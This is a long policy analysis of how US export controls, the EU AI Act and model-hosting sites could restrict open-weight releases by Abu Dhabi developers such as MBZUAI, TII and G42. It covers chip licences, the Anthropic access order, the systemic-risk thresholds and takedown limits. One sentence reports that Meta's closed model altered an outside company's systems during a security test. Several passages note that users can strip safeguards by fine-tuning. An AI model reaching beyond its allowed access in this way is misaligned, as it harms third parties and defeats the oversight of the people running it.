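The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, so it can control NVIDIA chips manufactured in Taiwan. BIS places the UAE in Country Group D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology. Sellers need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to countries in that group.

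The process works roughly like this:

1. The seller tells BIS which chips it wants to send, how many, who will use them and for what purpose.
2. BIS reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State.
3. It refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as security measures at the data centre, limits on who may use the chips, and regular reports.
4. The conditions still apply after the chips arrive, and passing the chips to another user in the same country can require new permission.
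5. If someone breaks the conditions, BIS can impose fines and refuse further licences.

BIS cannot switch off chips that have already arrived. Its strongest threat is to refuse to license the next shipment, which works best on a buyer that expects to need many more chips.

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* also allowed the agency to approve data centre operators it trusts in advance, instead of examining each shipment separately.

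### The terms for Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 came with a binding assurance agreement, which the two companies drew up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Both companies promised to follow high standards for secure and responsible AI development and to comply with American trade and security laws. They have described the agreement only in general terms. G42 had also begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems.

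The chips followed in stages. Microsoft has given its totals in the equivalent number of NVIDIA A100s, an older chip.

| Approval | Recipient | Quantity | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Press reports described a ban on access by staff linked to China and other embargoed countries |
| September 2025 | Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | Equivalent of another 60,400 A100s | Updated technology safeguards |
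| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s or their equivalent | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |

None of these public terms limits what the recipient may train or whether it may release the weights. They are mainly meant to keep China from obtaining the chips and the American models that run on them. The licences are confidential, so BIS may have added a private condition about models. G42's subsidiary published Jais 2 a month after the November approval, but this is weak evidence against such a condition, because the Jais team had trained the model on Cerebras machines in California.

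The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has attached a condition on model weights to chip exports to China and Macau. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for chips such as NVIDIA's H200 case by case when the buyer is in either place. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, if the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify and certify that nobody will transfer weights trained on the chips to a user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the data centre to manage and limit its customers' access for training and running models.

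A clause like this would rule out an open-weight release, because a developer cannot name everyone who will download the weights. As written, it covers only rented computing, so it would not apply to a developer that trained a model on its own chips. BIS could put a broader version into future licences for the UAE. That would be the most direct way to use chip controls to restrict releases, but there is no public sign that BIS has tried it.

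### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on renting chips over the internet. BIS had long held that a company does not export a chip by letting a foreign customer use it remotely. When Chinese companies could not import an American chip, they could therefore rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's earlier position to a January 2009 advisory opinion and finds that the new rule narrows it considerably without abandoning it.

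The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose parent company is headquartered there. Group D:5 covers China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It does not include the UAE, so the rule does not stop MBZUAI, TII or G42 from renting chips abroad for their own models.

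The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs affects G42 when it rents out chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By NVIDIA's published speed for the H200, that is about 760 chips. If G42 rented more than this to a Chinese company such as Moonshot, it could need a licence, even if it had imported the chips for a different purpose. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

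The rule also restores the formal licence requirement for chips going to D:4 countries such as the UAE. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Abu Dhabi therefore has a strong reason to check G42's customers carefully.

BIS justifies the rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks. But whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, so an Emirati university could use the same data centre to train a model with those abilities and publish the weights without breaking the rule.

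### How many chips a dangerous model would need

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 2.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the higher of the two earlier estimates for K2 Horizon's flagship. The developer has 2,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 40% of an H200's peak speed. Together they perform:

2,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^17 operations a second

The training time is then:

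2.8 × 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^17) = 3.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 40 days

The table extends the calculation to larger models and to the 35,000 newer chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42. It assumes that each of those chips sustains 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same share of peak speed as in the original calculation.

| Operations | 2,000 chips of the H200 class | 35,000 chips of the GB300 class |
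|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10^24 (about K2 Horizon's size) | 40 days | 22 hours |
| 10^25 | 145 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 4 years | 33 days |
| 10^27 | 40 years | 11 months |

These times are for a single uninterrupted run. A developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and synthetic training text, which together can take more computing than the final run. Even if the whole project took five times as much computing as the final run, a developer with 2,000 chips could finish it in under seven months.

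Refusing new licences would therefore do little to stop a model of K2 Horizon's size, but much more to stop one trained with 10^27 operations, which would take most of a year even with G42's full allocation. However, the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. K2 Horizon, for example, surpassed its predecessor with about half as much.

If BIS refused an export licence, Abu Dhabi's developers could still rent chips in the United States or Europe, as TII did when it trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud. Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, the Cerebras machines used for Jais 2, are in California, so their chips never needed an export licence. BIS could try to restrict such rentals too, but its November rule does not apply to Emirati customers.

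The chips may be more useful as a bargaining tool. Abu Dhabi is building a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts and needs American approval for the chips to fill it. If Washington approved the next large shipment only on condition that one dangerous model was withheld, the officials who oversee the three developers would probably agree. The bargain would work best with G42, which needs the chips for its business. MBZUAI needs far fewer, but some of the same officials oversee both institutions, so the threat would put indirect pressure on the university.

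American officials would have to want this outcome, though, and in 2025 their policy was moving in the opposite direction. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, favoured exporting American open-weight models over banning them. Washington might still object to a dangerous Emirati model, but it would have to explain why a foreign university should withhold its weights when American companies may publish theirs.

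### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It created a new control that applied directly to the weights of certain advanced closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of such a model if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations.

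The rule also covered some models made outside the United States. If a developer used advanced American chips to train a model above the threshold, BIS treated the weights as a product of American technology. A private model trained in Abu Dhabi on NVIDIA chips could have come under American law even if no American had worked on it.

But the rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since controlling them would have achieved little. Gomes quotes the official reasoning that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason for the exemption, that nobody can stop weights from spreading once they are published.

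Under the exemption, a laboratory in California with a closed model above the threshold might have needed a licence to send it to one hospital in Abu Dhabi, but not to publish it for anyone to download. The diffusion rule makes more sense as a way to keep secret American models from rivals than as a way to prevent misuse. Beijing's draft controls have a similar gap, because they offer automatic licences for open-source releases.

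It would not have stopped K2 Horizon, which was far below the threshold and would have been exempt once published.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS removed most of it, including the classification for model weights, in the November 2026 rule. The United States therefore has no standing rule that requires a licence for weights as such, although officials can still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter.

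### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, wherever that person was and even if they worked for Anthropic.

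An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Anyone who did could use a model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so by midnight it had switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. The administration lifted the controls 18 days after the first letter. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards and that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities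 elsewhere.

The episode showed that the US government could make a developer withdraw a model worldwide within hours. Anthropic could do this because it kept the weights on servers it controlled. The same letter would not remove copies of a K2 model that people had already downloaded.

Officials could also impose a broad restriction based on weak evidence, then restore access after learning more. A delay to an open-weight release would be just as easy to end.

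### The legal objections

Many of the legal objections to the June order concern the difference between using a model and having its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But for it to count, there must be a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

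The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because of how BIS treats a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the executable version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

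Mayer Brown also points out that the provision about foreign military intelligence cited in the letter applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the agency did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

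The objection about access would not help IFM much, because a download gives the recipient the whole model. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Wiley notes that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. The US government would therefore have a better argument for treating an open-weight release as an export than it had for treating a chat with Fable as one.

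It would face a different objection, because BIS's rules do not cover technology and software that a developer has released to the public without restricting redistribution. K2 Horizon, released under Apache 2.0, fits that description. Falcon-H1 is a slightly harder case because its licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the use restrictions. A developer could argue that the exception also protects the act of publishing, since otherwise nobody could publish anything new without permission. The government would answer that a model is subject to control until it is released. The June order did not settle this, because Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights.

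The US Constitution may be another obstacle. Gomes regards free speech as a real constraint because courts have protected computer code as expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A person can learn a method by reading source code but would learn very little by reading a model's 375 billion weights. Vagle nevertheless recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights.

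MBZUAI itself might not be able to use this defence, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. IFM's staff in California and Americans who wanted to receive the model would have a better claim.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticises the June letter on broader grounds, calling it "standardless" and noting that it rested on disputed technical facts. This criticism would also matter for a Gulf model, because if BIS blocked a K2 release without naming a capability threshold or publishing test results, Abu Dhabi could reasonably suspect that Washington was protecting American companies from a competitor.

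### Whether a similar order could reach a Gulf model

American jurisdiction would depend largely on where the developer trained the model and where it kept the weights. IFM's laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, gives the US government its best opportunity to claim jurisdiction. US export law applies to technology in the United States regardless of who owns it, and continues to apply to American-origin technology after it goes abroad.

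| Situation before release | Basis for an American order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are in California | Sending them abroad, or giving them to a foreign employee, can count as an export | Officials must learn of the danger in time |
| Developer trained the model in California and copied it to Abu Dhabi | American-origin technology can remain under US control abroad | Staff in Abu Dhabi could publish it anyway |
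| Developer trained and stored the model in Abu Dhabi on American chips | Weak since BIS removed the diffusion rule | BIS would probably need a new rule |
| Weights are already public | Almost none | The rules exempt published technology, and copies are everywhere |

Jais 2 would have fallen in the second row, assuming the finished weights went from the California machines to Abu Dhabi. K2 Horizon's position is less certain. The director of the Silicon Valley laboratory helped lead the project, but that does not establish where IFM trained the model or whether the weights count as American.

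Commerce could also choose a better legal basis than it used in June. Just Security explains that the export control statute lets the department privately tell American companies that they need a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That power would cover a letter to the Sunnyvale laboratory fairly well if tests showed that a K2 model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but much less well if the danger were ordinary cybercrime.

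The US government could also send letters to IFM's American partners, ordering Cerebras and Amazon, which already host K2 Horizon, not to host a later K2 or help prepare its release. This would inconvenience IFM, but someone in Abu Dhabi could still upload the weights. IFM could also keep its most sensitive weights out of California from the start, and an aggressive American order might encourage it to do so.

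BIS could reach a model trained entirely in Abu Dhabi by restoring the diffusion rule's control on foreign models trained with American chips. It would have to lower the threshold well below 10^26 operations, or base it on capability, and drop the exemption for published weights. BIS can act quickly because export control actions are exempt from the usual procedure, which allowed the January 2026 chip rule to take effect without advance public comment. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary classification for emerging technology, with technical criteria that developers could read in advance. That would be fairer than a secret letter, but it would not give BIS physical control over a server in Abu Dhabi.

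The more immediate problem is that American officials might not know about a dangerous model before its release. In Anthropic's case, another company warned officials about models that were already in use. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 after Moonshot had released it. A similar warning about a K2 model would come too late to stop its release. Cerebras or Amazon might receive the weights early to prepare their services, but neither has a known duty to test them for biological or cyber capabilities.

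Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". R Street holds that such controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number, so they would work for chips but not for weights.

Khawam's position seems closer to the truth. Weights stored on a secure server in Sunnyvale can be controlled before release, even though a file has no serial number, but a single copy elsewhere would defeat that control. Chips are harder to copy or hide, but 2,000 of them are enough for a model like K2 Horizon, so chip controls would catch only much larger projects.

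### American testing and foreign open models

By testing models before release, a government could learn of dangerous capabilities in time to act. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety review for frontier models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review's guidelines exempted open-weight models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the guidelines.

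How the framework treats foreign open-weight models is unknown. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) tentatively infers that the exemption also covers Chinese models ("would seem to"). Conner (2026), writing in October in *The Many Open Questions*, still found it unclear which models the framework covered. No public material on the framework mentions Gulf developers, and MBZUAI reported no American review when it released K2 Horizon a month after the framework began.

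MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a later version from review just because Meta plans to publish its weights. MacCarthy disagrees with the usual argument that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. People can also remove a closed model's safeguards, MacCarthy says, through fine-tuning or by training a copy on the model's answers.

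That answer understates the difference between open and closed models. But the usual reply is a poor argument against testing, because testers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

MacCarthy would require all models, foreign and domestic, to comply with American safety rules before entering the US market. This would put some pressure on MBZUAI, which wants American researchers and companies to use K2, though the university has little revenue to lose.

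An agreement with Abu Dhabi looks more promising than a market ban. G42 already has to meet reporting requirements for its chips, and the United States could ask for similar reports on models. Under the agreement, all three developers would give CAISI a private copy of any flagship model, with its test results, several weeks before publishing the weights. Washington could offer faster chip licences in return. American officials would have time to object, Abu Dhabi would have a clear procedure to follow, and the arrangement would not depend on whether a court considers the model American. The United States would have a stronger case if it first ended the exemption for its own open-weight developers, because it is not known to require as much of them.

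## European Union law and the sites that host the weights

The European Union's AI Act applies to a developer in Abu Dhabi that publishes weights for Europeans to download, but the Act's safety duties cover only models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the estimated totals for Falcon 180B, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon are all below that threshold. Hosting sites can delete a model's files, but deletion does little to stop determined attackers once copies have spread.

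### How the Act reaches Abu Dhabi

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count any model that generates language and took more than 10^23 operations to train as general-purpose. The main Falcon, Jais and K2 models easily qualify.

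Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The guidelines treat the developer who uploads the model as its provider, so the duties for K2 Horizon fall on MBZUAI, not Hugging Face. State backing does not change this, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

MBZUAI could argue on two grounds that the Act does not apply to it, but neither looks strong. The Act applies only if a model is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. But MBZUAI lets companies use K2 Horizon commercially, and cloud companies already offer access to it.

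A developer can also avoid being the model's provider under EU law by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. A company that later builds the model into a European product then becomes the provider instead. Meta has withheld rights to some of its Llama models from European companies in this way. MBZUAI could not do the same under Apache 2.0, which has no geographical limits.

IFM's Paris office could make the Act easier to enforce, though the office is not why the Act applies to K2. The Commission would have local staff to contact and perhaps assets from which to collect a fine.

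### What open-source developers are excused from

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
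| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The relief is mostly from paperwork, on the theory that an open release already makes public much of what the documents would contain. It does not apply if a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties for such models apply even if they are open-source.

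The Act allows the open release of a model with systemic risk, but the provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. That is hard when anyone can copy and retrain the weights. If a K2 model could help a novice make a biological weapon, MBZUAI would struggle to explain how refusals that users can remove had reduced the risk enough.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then, including Falcon 180B and Falcon-H1, have until August 2027 to comply. K2-V2, Jais 2 and K2 Horizon came out later, so the delay does not apply to them. The guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so TII could argue that a newer model built on Falcon-H1 also has until 2027.

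In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. The amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in a recital to that ban that providers are expected to respond to misuse with measures that are reasonable for the way they released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. This seems to reflect the fact that a developer cannot repair copies it does not control.

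### Whether Falcon's use policy costs it the relief

Apache 2.0 models such as K2 Horizon and Jais 2 meet the licence test. They keep the relief even if a cloud company charges for access, as long as the weights remain free. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for LLM360's K2 Think V2 calls its dataset licences "complicated", but the test concerns the model's licence.

Falcon is a harder case. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

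TII's bans on illegal use and on harming minors probably pass this test, and the ban on harmful false information might. The ban on "disparaging" others is less likely to pass, since a harsh but truthful restaurant review disparages the restaurant without endangering anyone. TII can also rewrite the policy at any time, so the Commission could not be sure that future restrictions would be proportionate. Falcon-H1 seems to have an arguable claim to the relief, which TII could strengthen by dropping the ban on disparagement and making the policy's text permanent.

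Falcon's licence could still count as open under the Commission's test, even though the index classes it as not open, because the index's criterion, approval by the Open Source Initiative, is stricter.

Some of the older models have clearer problems:

- **Falcon 180B** requires a separate licence for shared hosting. The guidelines list separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a model.
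- **The Jais models adapted from Llama 2** carry Meta's limit on companies with more than 700 million users. The guidelines also disqualify limits based on the number of users.
- **The consent form for the adapted 70B Jais** could be a further obstacle. Collecting personal data in return for access counts much like charging a price, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

If TII lost the open-source exemption, it would have to produce more documentation and appoint a representative in Europe. It would still have no duty to test whether Falcon could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the systemic risk threshold matters far more than the licence for dangerous capabilities.

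### How far the models are below the line

| Model | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 0.9 × 10^24 | 9% |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% |
| K2-V2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 50% |

These estimates use the simple formula applied to K2 earlier. The Commission's version uses the total number of weights and applies only to some dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The Act counts the operations actually performed, and the K2 Horizon flagship uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Applying the formula to all 375 billion of its weights would therefore overstate the count, giving 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

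Unlike the simple formula, the Commission's method also requires developers to count the computing used to generate synthetic training text, unless the text is publicly accessible. They need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger model that their own model is trained to imitate.

The flagship stays below the threshold even with these additions. If models the size of Qwen3-32B wrote all 10 trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's synthetic text, that would take about 6 × 10^23 operations. Adding that and another third for long texts brings the total to around 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold.

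Because public data is exempt, a developer close to the threshold could lower its official total by publishing more data, although the model would be no less capable and would be easier for outsiders to rebuild. IFM, for example, has published its pre-training data but not its mid-training data, so only the synthetic text in the mid-training data counts toward its total.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability, and the comparison of K2 Horizon with its weaker predecessors confirmed this. A low compute figure is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

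### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if training it took far less than 10^25 operations. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and reach among European businesses. The developer must follow the stricter rules as soon as the Commission notifies it of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

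One weakness of designation is that it might come too late for a dangerous Gulf model. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 floating-point operations in training should notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, which normally happens before the main training run. A developer below that threshold has no such duty, so the Commission might first learn what the model can do after people have downloaded it.

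The legal standard is also relative. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Dangerous capability thresholds are fixed, so a future K2 could cross one while trailing the best closed models. MBZUAI could then argue that its model did not meet the standard. The Commission could reply that the model had an equivalent impact, which the Act also allows it to consider. That argument would be fairly strong if thousands of companies had adopted the free weights, but collecting the evidence would take time.

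The rules are weaker still for people who modify a model. The Commission generally treats them as new providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, or about 8 × 10^23 operations for the K2 Horizon flagship. Training the model not to refuse requests would take a tiny fraction of that. The compute test is only indicative, and a modification that greatly changes the model's systemic risk could also make someone a new provider. Even so, someone who publishes a version of K2 without safeguards would probably have no duties as a model provider.

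### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI". In a case about K2, the Commission could take these steps:

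1. It talks to MBZUAI about compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues "a first tool of choice".
2. It demands documents and access for testing. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include the weights and all the access that the developer's own staff have.
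3. In an emergency, it orders interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the EU market.
4. It requires MBZUAI to reduce the risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after giving MBZUAI at least 21 days to respond to its findings.

The emergency power is the only one quick enough to matter just before a launch, but it requires both a danger and a prima facie finding by the Commission that the developer has broken the Act. If MBZUAI had no duty to test a K2 model for biological risks, it would not have broken the Act by failing to do so. The Commission could designate the model first, or point to some other breach, such as a missing copyright policy. A court might reasonably doubt that a copyright breach justified emergency action over a biological risk.

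An order could also apply only to the EU market. MBZUAI could block European visitors and publish everywhere else, but Europeans could still download the file by using a virtual private network to hide their location. A recall would not remove copies already on private disks.

The July amendments also added further powers, but accounts of their scope differ. The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for providers of general-purpose models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, ties the new powers to AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The second reading fits the structure of the Act better. On that reading, the penalties could apply to a K2 chatbot that MBZUAI ran for Europeans, but not to the weights alone.

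### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list TII, MBZUAI or G42 as signatories, nor does it list Meta, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its weights, did sign, so publishing weights does not prevent a developer from joining.

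A developer can legally decline to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way how it meets its duties, and it may receive more requests for information. For now this has little effect on the Abu Dhabi developers, because the code's safety chapter is meant for models with systemic risk.

MBZUAI could still adopt that chapter voluntarily, since the guidelines let providers of less powerful models do so. The chapter covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its signatories agree to produce a safety report before putting a model on the market. Signing would therefore fill the largest gap in the K2 Horizon evaluation and give MBZUAI a public commitment it lacks.

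### What hosts can remove, and under what rules

Hugging Face can delete a model, turn off its downloads or restrict who can see it. Its terms of service and content policy give it wide discretion, and as a private company it can stop hosting a file even if no one has found the file illegal.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, a host is not liable for illegal material that users upload if it does not know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts have no general duty to check what users upload, and the AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged. If a user reported that a K2 model broke the law, Hugging Face would have to consider the complaint. If the model was dangerous but legal, Hugging Face could remove it under its own rules or leave it up.

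The AI Act does not clearly fill this gap. It defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI *system* available, but weights alone are a model, which the Act treats separately.

Hugging Face has used its discretion to block a model before. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about AI, published GPT-4chan, which he had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive internet forum. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but left the model's page online. People had already copied the weights, and a version remained available through the Internet Archive. The model was more offensive than dangerous, so the case is weak evidence of how Hugging Face would treat a model that could help with weapons. But it does show that a host can act within days and still be too slow to prevent copying.

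Cloud companies have more control over the copies they run themselves. Amazon or Cerebras could switch off its K2 service and cut off every customer of that service. They have less control when a customer rents a server and loads a private copy, because they do not normally inspect what customers run. They can close the account if they find abuse, but the customer can move the file elsewhere.

A host's refusal would not prevent publication either. G42 runs its own cloud business, so an Abu Dhabi developer that Hugging Face turned away could publish the files from a server in the United Arab Emirates.

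### An hour, a week and a year after release

How quickly weights spread depends partly on their size. The K2 Horizon flagship is 758 gigabytes, which takes about 100 minutes to download at one gigabit a second, a fast home connection. A data centre with a connection ten times as fast needs about ten minutes. The compressed Falcon H1R is about 7 gigabytes and takes less than a minute on the same home connection.

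| Time of removal | Who probably has the weights | What removal still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Data centres, automatic mirrors and partners who received the files early | Keeps a very large model from most of the public; does much less for a small one |
| One week | Other hosting sites, cloud services and people who have compressed or retrained the model | Deters casual users and ends distribution by reputable services |
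| One year | Companies with products built on the model, and anyone who kept a copy | Very little against misuse, while disrupting honest users |

Removal within an hour could be worthwhile, but someone would already have to know that the model was dangerous. Testing how much a model helps with biological weapons can take weeks. Quick removal is therefore most plausible when the developer discovers its own mistake, such as uploading the wrong checkpoint, or receives a bad test result on launch day. Even then, the developer could not be sure that nobody had finished downloading the model.

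Once weights have been public for a week, removing them from a hosting site mainly makes them less convenient to obtain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from a European think tank, describes copies spreading across mirrors, torrents and peer-to-peer networks, where no single company can delete them. Removal also makes trustworthy copies harder to find, and some of the remaining copies may contain malware.

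After a year, an attacker could probably download a better model. Hosts might still remove the old one to show disapproval or comply with an order, but a hospital that relied on it would lose its usual source of files and updates.

Hosts could do more before a release than after it. Developers often prepare a launch with Hugging Face and the makers of software for running models, so these companies may know about a flagship model in advance. Hugging Face could ask for the results of biological and cyber tests before publishing a very large model. It could also require users to identify themselves, which would give investigators a list of the first people to download the model, though not of anyone who got a copy from them.

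### What a ban on open weights would involve

Since removal works so poorly, a government might consider banning open-weight releases altogether. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what form such a ban would take, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

Lawmakers would first need to define which models a ban covered. A limit of 10^25 operations would exclude every Abu Dhabi model in the table above. A limit based on dangerous capabilities would make more sense, but someone would have to test each model before release, and developers do not agree on what counts as too dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiers, in which a developer must provide stronger evidence of safety as its model becomes more capable. Research institutions already do something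 similar with sensitive medical data, by allowing downloads only by researchers whose credentials they have checked.

Lawmakers would also have to choose whom to punish. A ban on publishing could work against a company in Paris, and a ban on hosting could work against Hugging Face, but neither would stop TII from putting a file on a server in Abu Dhabi. To reach people who had already downloaded a model, governments would have to ban possession and search private computers, which would be intrusive and easy to evade. A ban is therefore realistic only for future models, and it would need the cooperation of the countries where developers work.

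Losing access to open weights would considerably weaken Europe's sovereignty. Europe has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Without open weights, many European companies would have to rent closed American models. But relying on Chinese open models is also a form of dependence, as the think tank points out. The same would be true of Emirati models, although nobody can switch off a copy that a European company already has.

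The think tank suggests that specialised data may be easier to control than models, because the datasets needed to adapt a model for biological weapons are often harder to get than the model itself. Restricting this data would be a much narrower measure than banning weights, and would not affect ordinary open models. The restriction would be less effective for K2 if IFM's own published data contained the dangerous material, so IFM would need to check its data before publishing it.
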